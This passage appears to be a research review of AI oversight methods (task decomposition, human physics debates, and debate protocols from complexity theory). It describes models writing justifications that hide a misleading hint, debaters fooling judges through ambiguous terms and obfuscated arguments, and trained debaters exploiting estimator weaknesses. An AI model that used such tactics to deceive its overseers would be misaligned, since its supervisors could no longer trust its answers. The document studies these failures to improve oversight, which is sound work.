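Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. That holds for moving a disk according to a given strategy, but it didn't hold for many steps in the movie-review study. If most judges overlook the same missing evidence, adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely to win the vote. Noise between workers has turned out to be manageable for models, but mistakes that most workers share remain.

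Errors in one part can also spread when a model manages the whole process. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write programs that call further copies of a model on pieces of a long text. Letting those copies make their own calls helped GPT-5 but reduced the average performance of the open model Qwen3-Coder, because Qwen3-Coder often wrote faulty code and had more chances to do so at each new level. On one test of labelling and counting thousands of entries, its score fell from 48 with one level of calls to 26 with two.

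### Seeing only one part

The relay programmers lost most of their time because they lacked context. Language models read far faster, but they can still misunderstand a passage when they see it in isolation. In one scene in *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he is asking her to dance. Wu and colleagues' model described the scene as a marriage proposal, even though it had summaries of earlier parts of the book.

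A more serious problem is evidence that is spread thinly across a text. In a novel, resentment may build through details that are each too small to make it into a chapter summary. Ought had met the same problem in its work with movie reviews, where a paragraph could praise a film even though no single sentence did. Splitting the text into smaller parts doesn't help, because no one part contains the meaning.

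Keeping information from a worker can also be useful. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. For example, if a user hints at a wrong answer, a model may adopt it and then write a justification that never mentions the hint. The researchers tried three ways of reasoning on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In the first, ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step before answering. In the second, it writes and answers subquestions in one context. In the third, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question.

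| Method | Accuracy | Effect of cutting the reasoning short | Effect of inserting mistakes | Change in accuracy with a misleading context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 |

The two middle columns measure how much the final answer depends on the written reasoning, and higher is better. Separate contexts did best on all three measures of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about four points. They protected the model from misleading hints because a copy of the model that never sees the hint can't follow it. Writing subquestions in a single context left the model slightly more vulnerable to the hints than ordinary chain of thought did.

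Reasoning is useful to a supervisor when the final answer really depends on the steps, but this dependence also makes a mistake in one step more likely to spoil the answer. The answer is then as fragile as Ought's argument trees.

Newer systems build the separation into the model. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that pauses when it reaches a subproblem, solves it in a fresh context, and brings back only the answer. In the follow-up, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the running copy again reads only the part it is working on. Zhang and colleagues' system is less strict. It stores the full text outside the model, but the model, unlike Ought's judges, can search that text again at any time and so can correct a bad first reading.

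### Choosing the split

In 2019, Ought also trained GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, to split questions such as which of a scientist's schools was founded most recently. With web searches, the system answered about 30% correctly. In EleutherAI's tests on harder mathematical word problems, GPT-3 got 22% right with worked examples in its instructions, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers suspected that the examples left out the difficult part, working out what the steps should be.

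For a time, people split the tasks for the models. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought's developers did this by hand for questions about scientific papers. They ran a simple version, looked for the step that had failed, split or rewrote that step, and tried again. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial rose from 25% to 65% on 20 test papers. Accuracy also rose from 53% to 70% on how well participants had stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers.

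Their most carefully reasoned split mattered least. The developers had the model decide whether a trial had used a placebo the way they would themselves, by listing the groups in the trial and checking whether one had received a placebo. They also had it check each paragraph separately. Together the two methods raised accuracy from 71% to 98%, but almost all of the gain came from checking paragraphs separately, and a simple keyword search reached 94%. The model's main problem had been finding the relevant text, and a mechanical split into paragraphs was enough for that.

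Current models can choose useful splits themselves, though not reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a task that involves comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. It scored 0.1 out of 100 when answering directly, and 43.9 with access to code but no further model calls. With three levels of calls, it scored 76.0, at an average cost of 39 cents per task. Code accounted for more of the gain than splitting did, but splitting still added 32.1 points.

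On a test of long chains of reasoning, the same approach raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its score on the mathematics questions from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints about how to split the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. The model could evidently solve many of the parts but had divided the problems badly. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's first attempt at a split strongly affected its final result, even though it often recovered from a poor start.

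### Better answers or better supervision

Most of these systems use splitting to get better answers, which researchers check against an answer key. Meyerson and colleagues' system needed no supervisor because the puzzle has a known solution, and every prompt included the strategy. No one checked the calls that Zhang and colleagues' models made. This work is good evidence that splitting can extend what a model can do, which Christiano and colleagues had to assume in 2018, but weak evidence that a person could rely on the result without an answer key.

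*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) compares the amplification loop to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that searched ahead for better moves and then learned to play them without searching. After 36 hours of training, it had surpassed a version that had trained for months. The article suggests that language models could also improve by thinking for longer and then training on the results. The rules of Go determine who has won, but when amplification is used for supervision, the only standard is the person's judgment in splitting questions and combining answers. If that judgment is poor, the model learns to reproduce it.

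Wu and colleagues came closest to testing supervision, since their raters shaped a model's behaviour on books they had not read. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning, as a supervisor would need it to. Reppert and colleagues' developers inspected individual steps, but they could always use the right answers to work out where to look. A supervisor of a more capable system would have to find the bad step without those answers.

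*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that human task splitting won't scale to complex tasks, and proposes training reasoning models to split them into parts that a human-level AI can solve. That would remove the work that overwhelmed Ought's volunteers, but the overseer would then have to judge whether the parts together answer the question. Ought's judges got this kind of judgment wrong when they overlooked missing evidence.

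Apart from the malicious experts in Ought's 2019 contests, none of the workers or models answering subquestions in these experiments gave wrong answers on purpose. Deliberately misleading answers from a model could do more damage than mistakes. If a model can spread a flaw across so many steps that no one can find it, as people did in debates about physics, amplification is as vulnerable as debate.

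## Human debates on physics problems and the obfuscated arguments problem

A team led by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran the physics debates at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, with people in every role. Two debaters who knew the subject well argued before a judge who knew little physics. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other had to defend a wrong one.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, compare training an AI system to paying a physicist. If you pay a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson, you can expect lazy and incorrect answers. Rules that reward a human expert for honesty might work for an AI system too. If nobody can find such rules for people, training systems that know more than any expert will probably also be difficult.

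### A melting ice cube

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and melting doesn't change the ice's weight. The air weighs almost nothing, but many people feel that the bubble must make a difference.

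Nothing was hidden from the judge, so this was an early test of a capability gap. The team had also tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read in full, but preferred physics because it forced judges to deal with unfamiliar concepts. They gave up on a question about slinkies because none of the debaters could explain the behavior shown in videos.

At first, the team planned to show debate transcripts to large numbers of online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no debate, or only one side's explanation. But the workers rushed, and even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The team then set a simpler but much harder target, that judges should be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They wanted lying to be a clear disadvantage,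 which a small statistical improvement would not have shown.

The researchers later screened judges with a short test. To qualify, a person had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

The team published no accuracy figures. They ran debates, looked at how the dishonest side succeeded, changed the rules and tried again, and Barnes sometimes argued both sides alone. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work. The evidence is therefore qualitative. It shows which tricks worked on some judges, but not how often they worked or how much each new rule helped.

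### Closing the loopholes

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and dishonest debaters avoided difficult questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The opponent pretended not to understand the question, then asked a different one. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides kept repeating the best part of their case.

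Barnes told Filan that a more careful reader would not necessarily have done better. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which mistake to look into. The team therefore let the debaters, who can tell, choose what to examine in structured rounds. Each debater supports their answer with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and objects to the other's claims. One disputed claim then becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last and narrowest dispute.

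The team illustrated these rules with prime numbers. The dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. In the next round, the debaters disagree about whether there are four or five primes up to 10, and then about whether there are one or two between 5 and 10, which anyone can check.

"Between 5 and 10" may or may not include 5. If it does, there are two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, there is only one prime, 7. A dishonest debater can switch between these meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacks. Structured rounds made this easier, because a short claim out of context can usually mean several things.

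In the physics debates, the word "displacement", meaning the space that something takes up below the waterline, caused trouble because it was ambiguous. A dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill over, but that displacement doesn't increase. The honest debater could try to explain this to the judge, but the explanation didn't work reliably in so few characters.

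To fix this, the team introduced cross-examination, an idea that Barnes credits to Chelsea Voss. The system saves a copy of a debater when they make a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" includes the air. The copy isn't told which step is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. If it says "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If the copy gives different answers when asked repeatedly, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge. In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle a larger class of problems, known as NEXP.

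Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters relied on good faith. If an answer in cross-examination surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the original statement and replayed the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice, but there has been little follow-up. In *Cognitive Science*, part of a 2025 research agenda, the British government's AI Security Institute points out that Michael and colleagues' human debates did not use cross-examination, and asks whether anyone can reproduce its benefit.

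A debater can also mislead a judge using only true statements. If they break the problem down in an unhelpful way, those statements can together suggest the wrong answer, and the honest debater has no false claim to attack. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes rule changes meant to deal with this. The debaters argue about which of two answers is better, instead of whether a claim is true. Each round also includes the question of which answer is better given everything said in that round. The honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round and explain why the true statements don't support the conclusion.

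Structured rounds created another loophole. If chance decides which side chooses the next dispute, a dishonest debater can return to the same question every time they get to choose, and the debate may never reach a claim that the judge can assess. The team therefore required debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose the next dispute. An honest debater who has found a real flaw can do this several times, because exposing the flaw wins the debate and earns the points back, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument only loses points. If neither side will give up points, the debate ends.

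Debaters also had to be able to admit uncertainty without losing for it. Suppose the honest debater says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the opponent says 99.99%. If the debater with the better forecast wins, the opponent wins 98% of the time just by being overconfident. The team solved this by scoring debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes, so that debaters do best on average by stating what they believe.

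### A flaw that neither side can find

These rules rely on the honest debater knowing where the opponent's argument goes wrong. While playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes found a case where that wasn't true. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, or someone could use the pipes to build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that water from one pipe would go farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

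A judge might still have sided with the honest debater, because the point about perpetual motion is simpler. But the team wanted the debate to come down to one small claim, because they expected that comparing the overall strength of two large arguments would work badly in fields the judge doesn't understand. Here the honest debater didn't know which claim to choose.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could create this situation on purpose and, as far as they could tell, could do so for every physics question they had been studying. They called the problem obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion that contains a small number of false steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are false. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this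 to reviewing the work of a programmer who has put everything into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer can say exactly where they are.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published those primes. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a standard mathematical test shows that the number isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test works. (The test can show this without finding the factors.) The dishonest debater says no, chooses a large number X, and makes two claims:

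1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims must be false, and both debaters know it. But the honest debater can't always tell which one. If they could, they could keep narrowing the range until they found the factors, which is far beyond their ability. So the honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

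Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that checking a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so if the opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. But in the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart.

### Why the judge can't tell

The chance of finding a false step depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the honest debater doesn't know which are false, so the best they can do is have steps checked at random.

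| False steps | Chance that ten checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 900 |
| 10 | about 10% | about 205 |
| 100 | about 65% | 22 |

If only one step is false, the honest debater has to check almost the entire argument to find it. Debate is supposed to avoid this by going straight to the flaw. Each debate ends at a single step, so an honest debater who has to guess would reach the false one about once in 1,000 debates.

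Now suppose the same argument is sound. The dishonest debater says it contains a mistake somewhere but they can't find it. The judge again sees a long, complicated argument, one debater who says it can be trusted and another who says it probably contains an error. Any step the judge checks will be correct, but that would almost always be true of the flawed argument too.

Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments are often no shorter than dishonest ones, so a judge can't rely on length to tell them apart. For two of the physics questions, they wrote out less than half of the honest argument. Each already had around 30 steps, and an error in any one of many steps could have ruined the argument. The debaters' estimates for individual steps were also very close; the largest gap was about 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99%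 sure about a step, which is probably too much to ask of someone who doesn't know the subject.

An expert may still find an obfuscated argument suspicious. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look odd if it avoided energy, because using energy usually simplifies such problems. In quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a normal argument looks like. A commenter on the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is suspicious. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step but doubted it would be enough. The honest debater's suspicion may come from having solved hundreds of similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into a step-by-step case for a layperson.

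The judge could also reject every long argument that depends on all its steps being right. That would stop obfuscated arguments, but it would rule out many true conclusions. Prover-estimator debate, a recent protocol for dealing with the problem, similarly rejects arguments that small errors could overturn, even if they are correct (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025).

If there is enough time to check every step, debate is unnecessary because the debaters can write out their arguments in full for a model trained to imitate a human checker. For longer arguments, Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate is reliable only if the argument would still hold with a few false steps. An argument based on several independent lines of evidence can meet that condition, but a long proof usually can't. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that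 are either short enough to check in full or robust enough to withstand a few errors.

The discussion below their post describes an equivalent problem for amplification. A system can split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer, then combine the model's replies into a wrong answer. An overseer may not be able to tell this from a good split without checking the whole tree of subquestions.

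Researchers still do not know how often a skilled liar could produce such arguments. Barnes and Christiano wrote several, judged them convincing and became pessimistic about debate. When a commenter asked whether they had had other experts look for the flaws, Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically. In the interview with Filan a few months later, Barnes said they hadn't robustly shown the problem in experiments and that other people shouldn't necessarily be convinced.

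### Looking for it in language models

Researchers still take the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls it the main way debate could fail to give the same result as a full examination of the argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes ways around it as an area of active research. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) calls it a major obstacle, which theorists have avoided only for questions that can be split in a sufficiently stable way. All three cite the 2020 physics work as the source of the problem. No published experiment has cleanly demonstrated it in a debate between language models.

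A clean demonstration of an obfuscated argument would have to show that both debaters know the conclusion is false, that neither can find the false step with the time and computing power they have, and that the judge can't distinguish the argument from an honest one. Simpler forms of deception don't meet these conditions. A consultant who hides an inconvenient passage knows where it is, and an opponent with the same text could find it. Anyone who had read the whole movie review could have noticed the gaps that Ought's judges missed. The debater who played with the meaning of "displacement" knew what was wrong with the argument.

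It also matters whether the debaters are equally capable. If a strong model beats a weaker one with an argument that the weaker one can't follow, the experiment can't show whether an equally capable opponent would have found the flaw. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving says that the theory assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and computing power, such as two copies of one model.

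Most experiments with language models were unlikely to reveal the obfuscated arguments problem. In debates about stories, a debater can usually check a claim by rereading the text. Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original debate paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Barnes suggested using well-informed, trained judges and, as the physics team had, testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably, instead of whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Judges in Michael and colleagues' study still got 16% of the questions wrong after a debate, and that figure doesn't show whether any of the errors came from flaws that the honest debater couldn't find.

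Debates in more recent studies can also be too short. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested debates on 28 programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzle questions. Each debate had at most one critique and one rebuttal, and the group left for future work protocols that repeatedly split a problem into smaller claims. Even so, a critic would often name several supposed mistakes, realise that they weren't mistakes, and only then find a real one, by which time the judge no longer trusted the critic. This looks a little like the physics debates, but the researchers had turned off the models' private reasoning to save money. The critics therefore had to search for mistakes while writing to the judge, and better preparation might have solved the problem.

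*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Guan and Hou note that earlier debate experiments with language models did not address obfuscation. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, using the prover-estimator protocol. One copy split answers to QuALITY questions about long stories into smaller claims, and the other estimated how likely each claim was to be true. Larger models checked the final claims. The training failed. The models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimates or made the debate uninformative.

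This is evidence that the proposed remedy is hard to train, at least with a very small model, but it doesn't show that obfuscated arguments caused the failure. Before training, the estimator sometimes didn't produce a valid probability. The researchers measured how accurate the estimates were, how much reward the other model earned and how far training changed it. Those measures can't show whether a model knew an argument was false but couldn't find the mistake.

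Researchers also lack suitable questions. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, another part of the 2025 agenda, asked for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could succeed with obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, proposed a dataset for studying how often honest debaters can find arguments that survive small errors. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge, without seeing it, would decide whether the proof used some other theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct but used unusual techniques. The honest debater would then have to explain why a textbook author would be unlikely to choose that proof, which requires the sort of experience that Barnes had found hard to put into a debate.

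By 2025, Barnes was less sure that the problem would be common in practice. The physics team's method for producing obfuscated arguments might not work for every false claim. The honest debaters might have chosen poor tactics, and could perhaps have won by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes still thought it was easy to find cases where the honest debater has no winning argument, and mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. The model may translate a sentence correctly because of patterns across millions of other sentences, but have no short argument that would convince a judge who doesn't speak the language.

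## What complexity theory guarantees, and what has been tested

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that ideal debaters can lead a limited judge to the right answer on an enormous range of questions. This result, debate's best-known theorem, seemed to rule out the problem the physics team ran into, but it assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the false step in an opponent's argument. Researchers have since looked for guarantees that also hold when the honest debater can't find that step.

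### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory groups problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Deciding whether a number is prime is a problem in P.

NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. For example, a school may struggle to find a timetable without clashes but can easily check a proposed one for clashes.

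PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples are working out who wins a game of limited length if both sides play perfectly, and counting an exponentially large collection of objects one by one. Each class contains the one before it.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, and ask which questions it can settle as the debate gets longer. In the table, *q* is the question, ∃*x* means "there is a statement *x*", and ∀*y* means "for every reply *y*".

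| What the judge does | Formula | Class | Comparable training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the question alone | H(*q*) | P | Supervised learning |
| Checks one answer | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Hears an answer and a reply | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P, one level above NP | A two-round game |
| Hears a debate whose length can grow with the question | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE | A game with a variable number of rounds |

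The theorem covers the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, over a polynomial number of turns, gives the right answer. The proof takes a few lines because mathematicians already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with machine learning an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

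### Twenty-six primes

A larger version of the physics team's prime-counting debate shows how a judge can settle a question that is too big to check. There are 25 primes up to 100. If Alice says there are 26, she has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until one number is left for the judge to check.

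| Range in dispute | Primes Alice claims | Actual primes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89 to 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89 to 94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89 to 91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to do some addition and check whether 91 is prime. It isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91, so Bob wins. This debate took six splits, and no debate about the first hundred numbers needs more than seven. If Alice had said 25 and answered truthfully throughout, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

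The saving grows quickly with the size of the range, and a debate about all numbers of up to 60 digits would take only about 200 splits. But Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10³⁰ steps for a range that large. The theorem assumes that he can identify the right half, so its guarantee doesn't cover obfuscated arguments, where he can't. He then has to guess at every split, and he will almost certainly end up at a number about which Alice is telling the truth.

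### When the assumptions fail

Optimal play is also a demanding assumption. If Bob picks the half without the lie, Alice can tell the truth from then on and win. If Bob picked the correct half 95% of the time, he would get through seven splits without a mistake in only about 70% of debates.

The judge also has to be right. Alice's false prime was 91, which many people would take for a prime, and a judge who makes that mistake will let her win. Because the liar chooses where to lie, a judge who is right about almost every number could still pick the wrong winner in almost every debate.

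If the debaters still have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Nobody could write out such a proof, but Bob can ask separate copies of Alice about different lines of it and expose any contradictions. Researchers can get the same effect with a language model by deleting the earlier messages before asking the next question.

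Kovařík and Carey assume perfect debaters and limit how much the judge can take in. Their most favourable case is a question on which every fact is independent evidence. Each fact then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, the order of speaking makes no difference, and both debaters do best by giving the same answer. But that answer can be wrong if the debate is too short.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds. Five facts each double the odds and two facts each divide them by four, so all seven together make the odds two to one in favour, or a probability of 67%. If each debater can reveal only two facts, the judge hears two that double the odds and two that divide them by four, and ends up at 20%. With five turns each, the judge hears all seven facts and reaches 67%. A short debate therefore favours the side whose evidence comes in a few large pieces, which puts a model at a disadvantage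 when its knowledge comes from millions of small clues.

Kovařík and Carey also prove a more encouraging result for questions on which each fact matters at most half as much as the one before. If the debaters reveal the facts one binary digit at a time, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L* / 2^⌊√*N*⌋, where *L* limits how sharply the answer can change with the facts. The error is at most *L*/16 after 16 rounds and at most about *L*/1000 after 100, so the judge can get close to the truth long before hearing all the facts.

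### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept a smaller range of problems in exchange for a guarantee that covers debaters with limited computing power. Their basic protocol is simple:

1. Alice does the task and writes down every step. Where a step needs human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
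3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question.

If the task takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, only slightly more than doing the task. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with *T*. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because every step is visible and the honest debater can check them all in about the time its opponent took to write them.

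Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of their result for questions on which people disagree. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves one out and predicts that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

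This version requires that small changes in the probabilities of human judgments change the final answer by at most *K* times the largest of those changes. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*², so the method saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the main theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

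The number of human judgments is constant but can be large. With the numbers in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 would require millions of judgments on the disputed step. Proofs like this often use constants much larger than necessary, and the Lean version has different ones, but the theorem does not establish that an affordable number of raters would be enough.

For an open-ended task, Alice also has to propose a solution and justify it. If the honest debater has a solution that people could check, the guarantee covers NP, or a similar class called MA when judgment is noisy. In MA, the checker may use randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time. This guarantee covers only arguments that a patient person could have checked from beginning to end, far less than the exponentially large trees of argument covered by the original PSPACE theorem.

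Even that may be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, points out that a model may learn shortcuts whose justification, in steps that people can judge, would be as long as its training data. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps, and a person would need another 1,000 to follow each of them. The full argument would then have a million steps. Alice could avoid most of that work by writing the short version and expanding only the step that Bob disputes. But Bob would then have to know which of the 1,000 steps is false, which was also the problem in the physics debates.

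### Giving the other side probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They then split that subclaim in the same way, until a person can judge what is left. The further off Bob's probability was, the more Alice earns if she got the direction right, and the more she loses if she got it wrong.

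Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess the false one, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten. Here he can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that 90% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing unless she knows something about where the flaw is.

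Bob can't get away with careless estimates, because Alice also earns points if they contradict each other. His estimates are consistent here, because he began by saying that the main claim was false, and a claim that needs all ten subclaims to be true is false if one of them is false.

But Bob could say the same about a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true and he still gives each 90%, Alice can show only that he was slightly wrong about one. The protocol can't reliably distinguish this case from the previous one, so it rejects arguments that depend on every part being right.

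*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes this precise with a condition called stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The split is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, whatever ε is and however the errors fall together. A low ρ means that small errors stay small. For an argument with 99 subclaims, ρ depends heavily on how they support the conclusion:

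| Rule for the conclusion | Subclaims that are true | Reversals needed to change the conclusion | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All must be true | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Most must be true | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Most must be true | 66 | 17 | about 4 |

In the last row, a liar has to be wrong about 17 of the 66 supporting subclaims, roughly one in four, which is too many to hide.

Stability also determines how much an honest prover can expect to earn. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching Bob late in the debate outweighs anything Alice lost earlier. Over *d* rounds of splitting, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim expects at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) of the largest reward. With three rounds, this minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, which would be very hard to distinguish from training noise.

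If honest, stable arguments exist for nearly all the questions, and training reaches the equilibrium the theorem describes, Alice answers all but a small share of the questions correctly. Without stable arguments, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but it should not reward a false one, because Bob can still stop Alice from gaining by lying.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still win with a false answer on some of them. Bob may also need far more computing power than Alice if she makes many subclaims, because the proven limit on his work grows with *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. Going from five subclaims to ten multiplies that limit by 65,536, and with one subclaim for each of the 99 studies in the table, it would be far too large to be practical.

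The most serious weakness is that the proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure nobody could run. The procedure repeatedly corrects his estimates, and each correction requires the true answers. The theorem therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will produce one. Three researchers who later joined the project also found and fixed an error in the first published version's definition of stability.

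### Choosing at random

Four of the six researchers behind the corrected version of prover-estimator debate have since designed a protocol that doesn't rely on estimates. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first works out whether her conclusion depends too much on a few of them. If it does, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter most.

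If Alice falsely says that two thirds of published papers support a claim, at least a quarter of the papers she lists must not support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. If she says that 50 out of 99 support it, a single listed paper that doesn't would change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. He can object to this second argument without knowing whether any of the papers fails to support the claim.

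The chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ in each round, or 1/ρ^*d* over *d* rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, and about 290 debates have a 99% chance of catching it at least once. Checking every branch of the same argument, with 99 subclaims at each split, would take 970,299 judgments.

Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question separately. The researchers also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask human judges questions, without seeing how they reach their answers. This gives mathematical support to Barnes and Christiano's conclusion from the physics debates that long arguments are safe to rely on only if they still hold when a few steps are false. Mathematical proofs usually don't, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator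 Debate* suggests having a computer check them and keeping debate for messier evidence.

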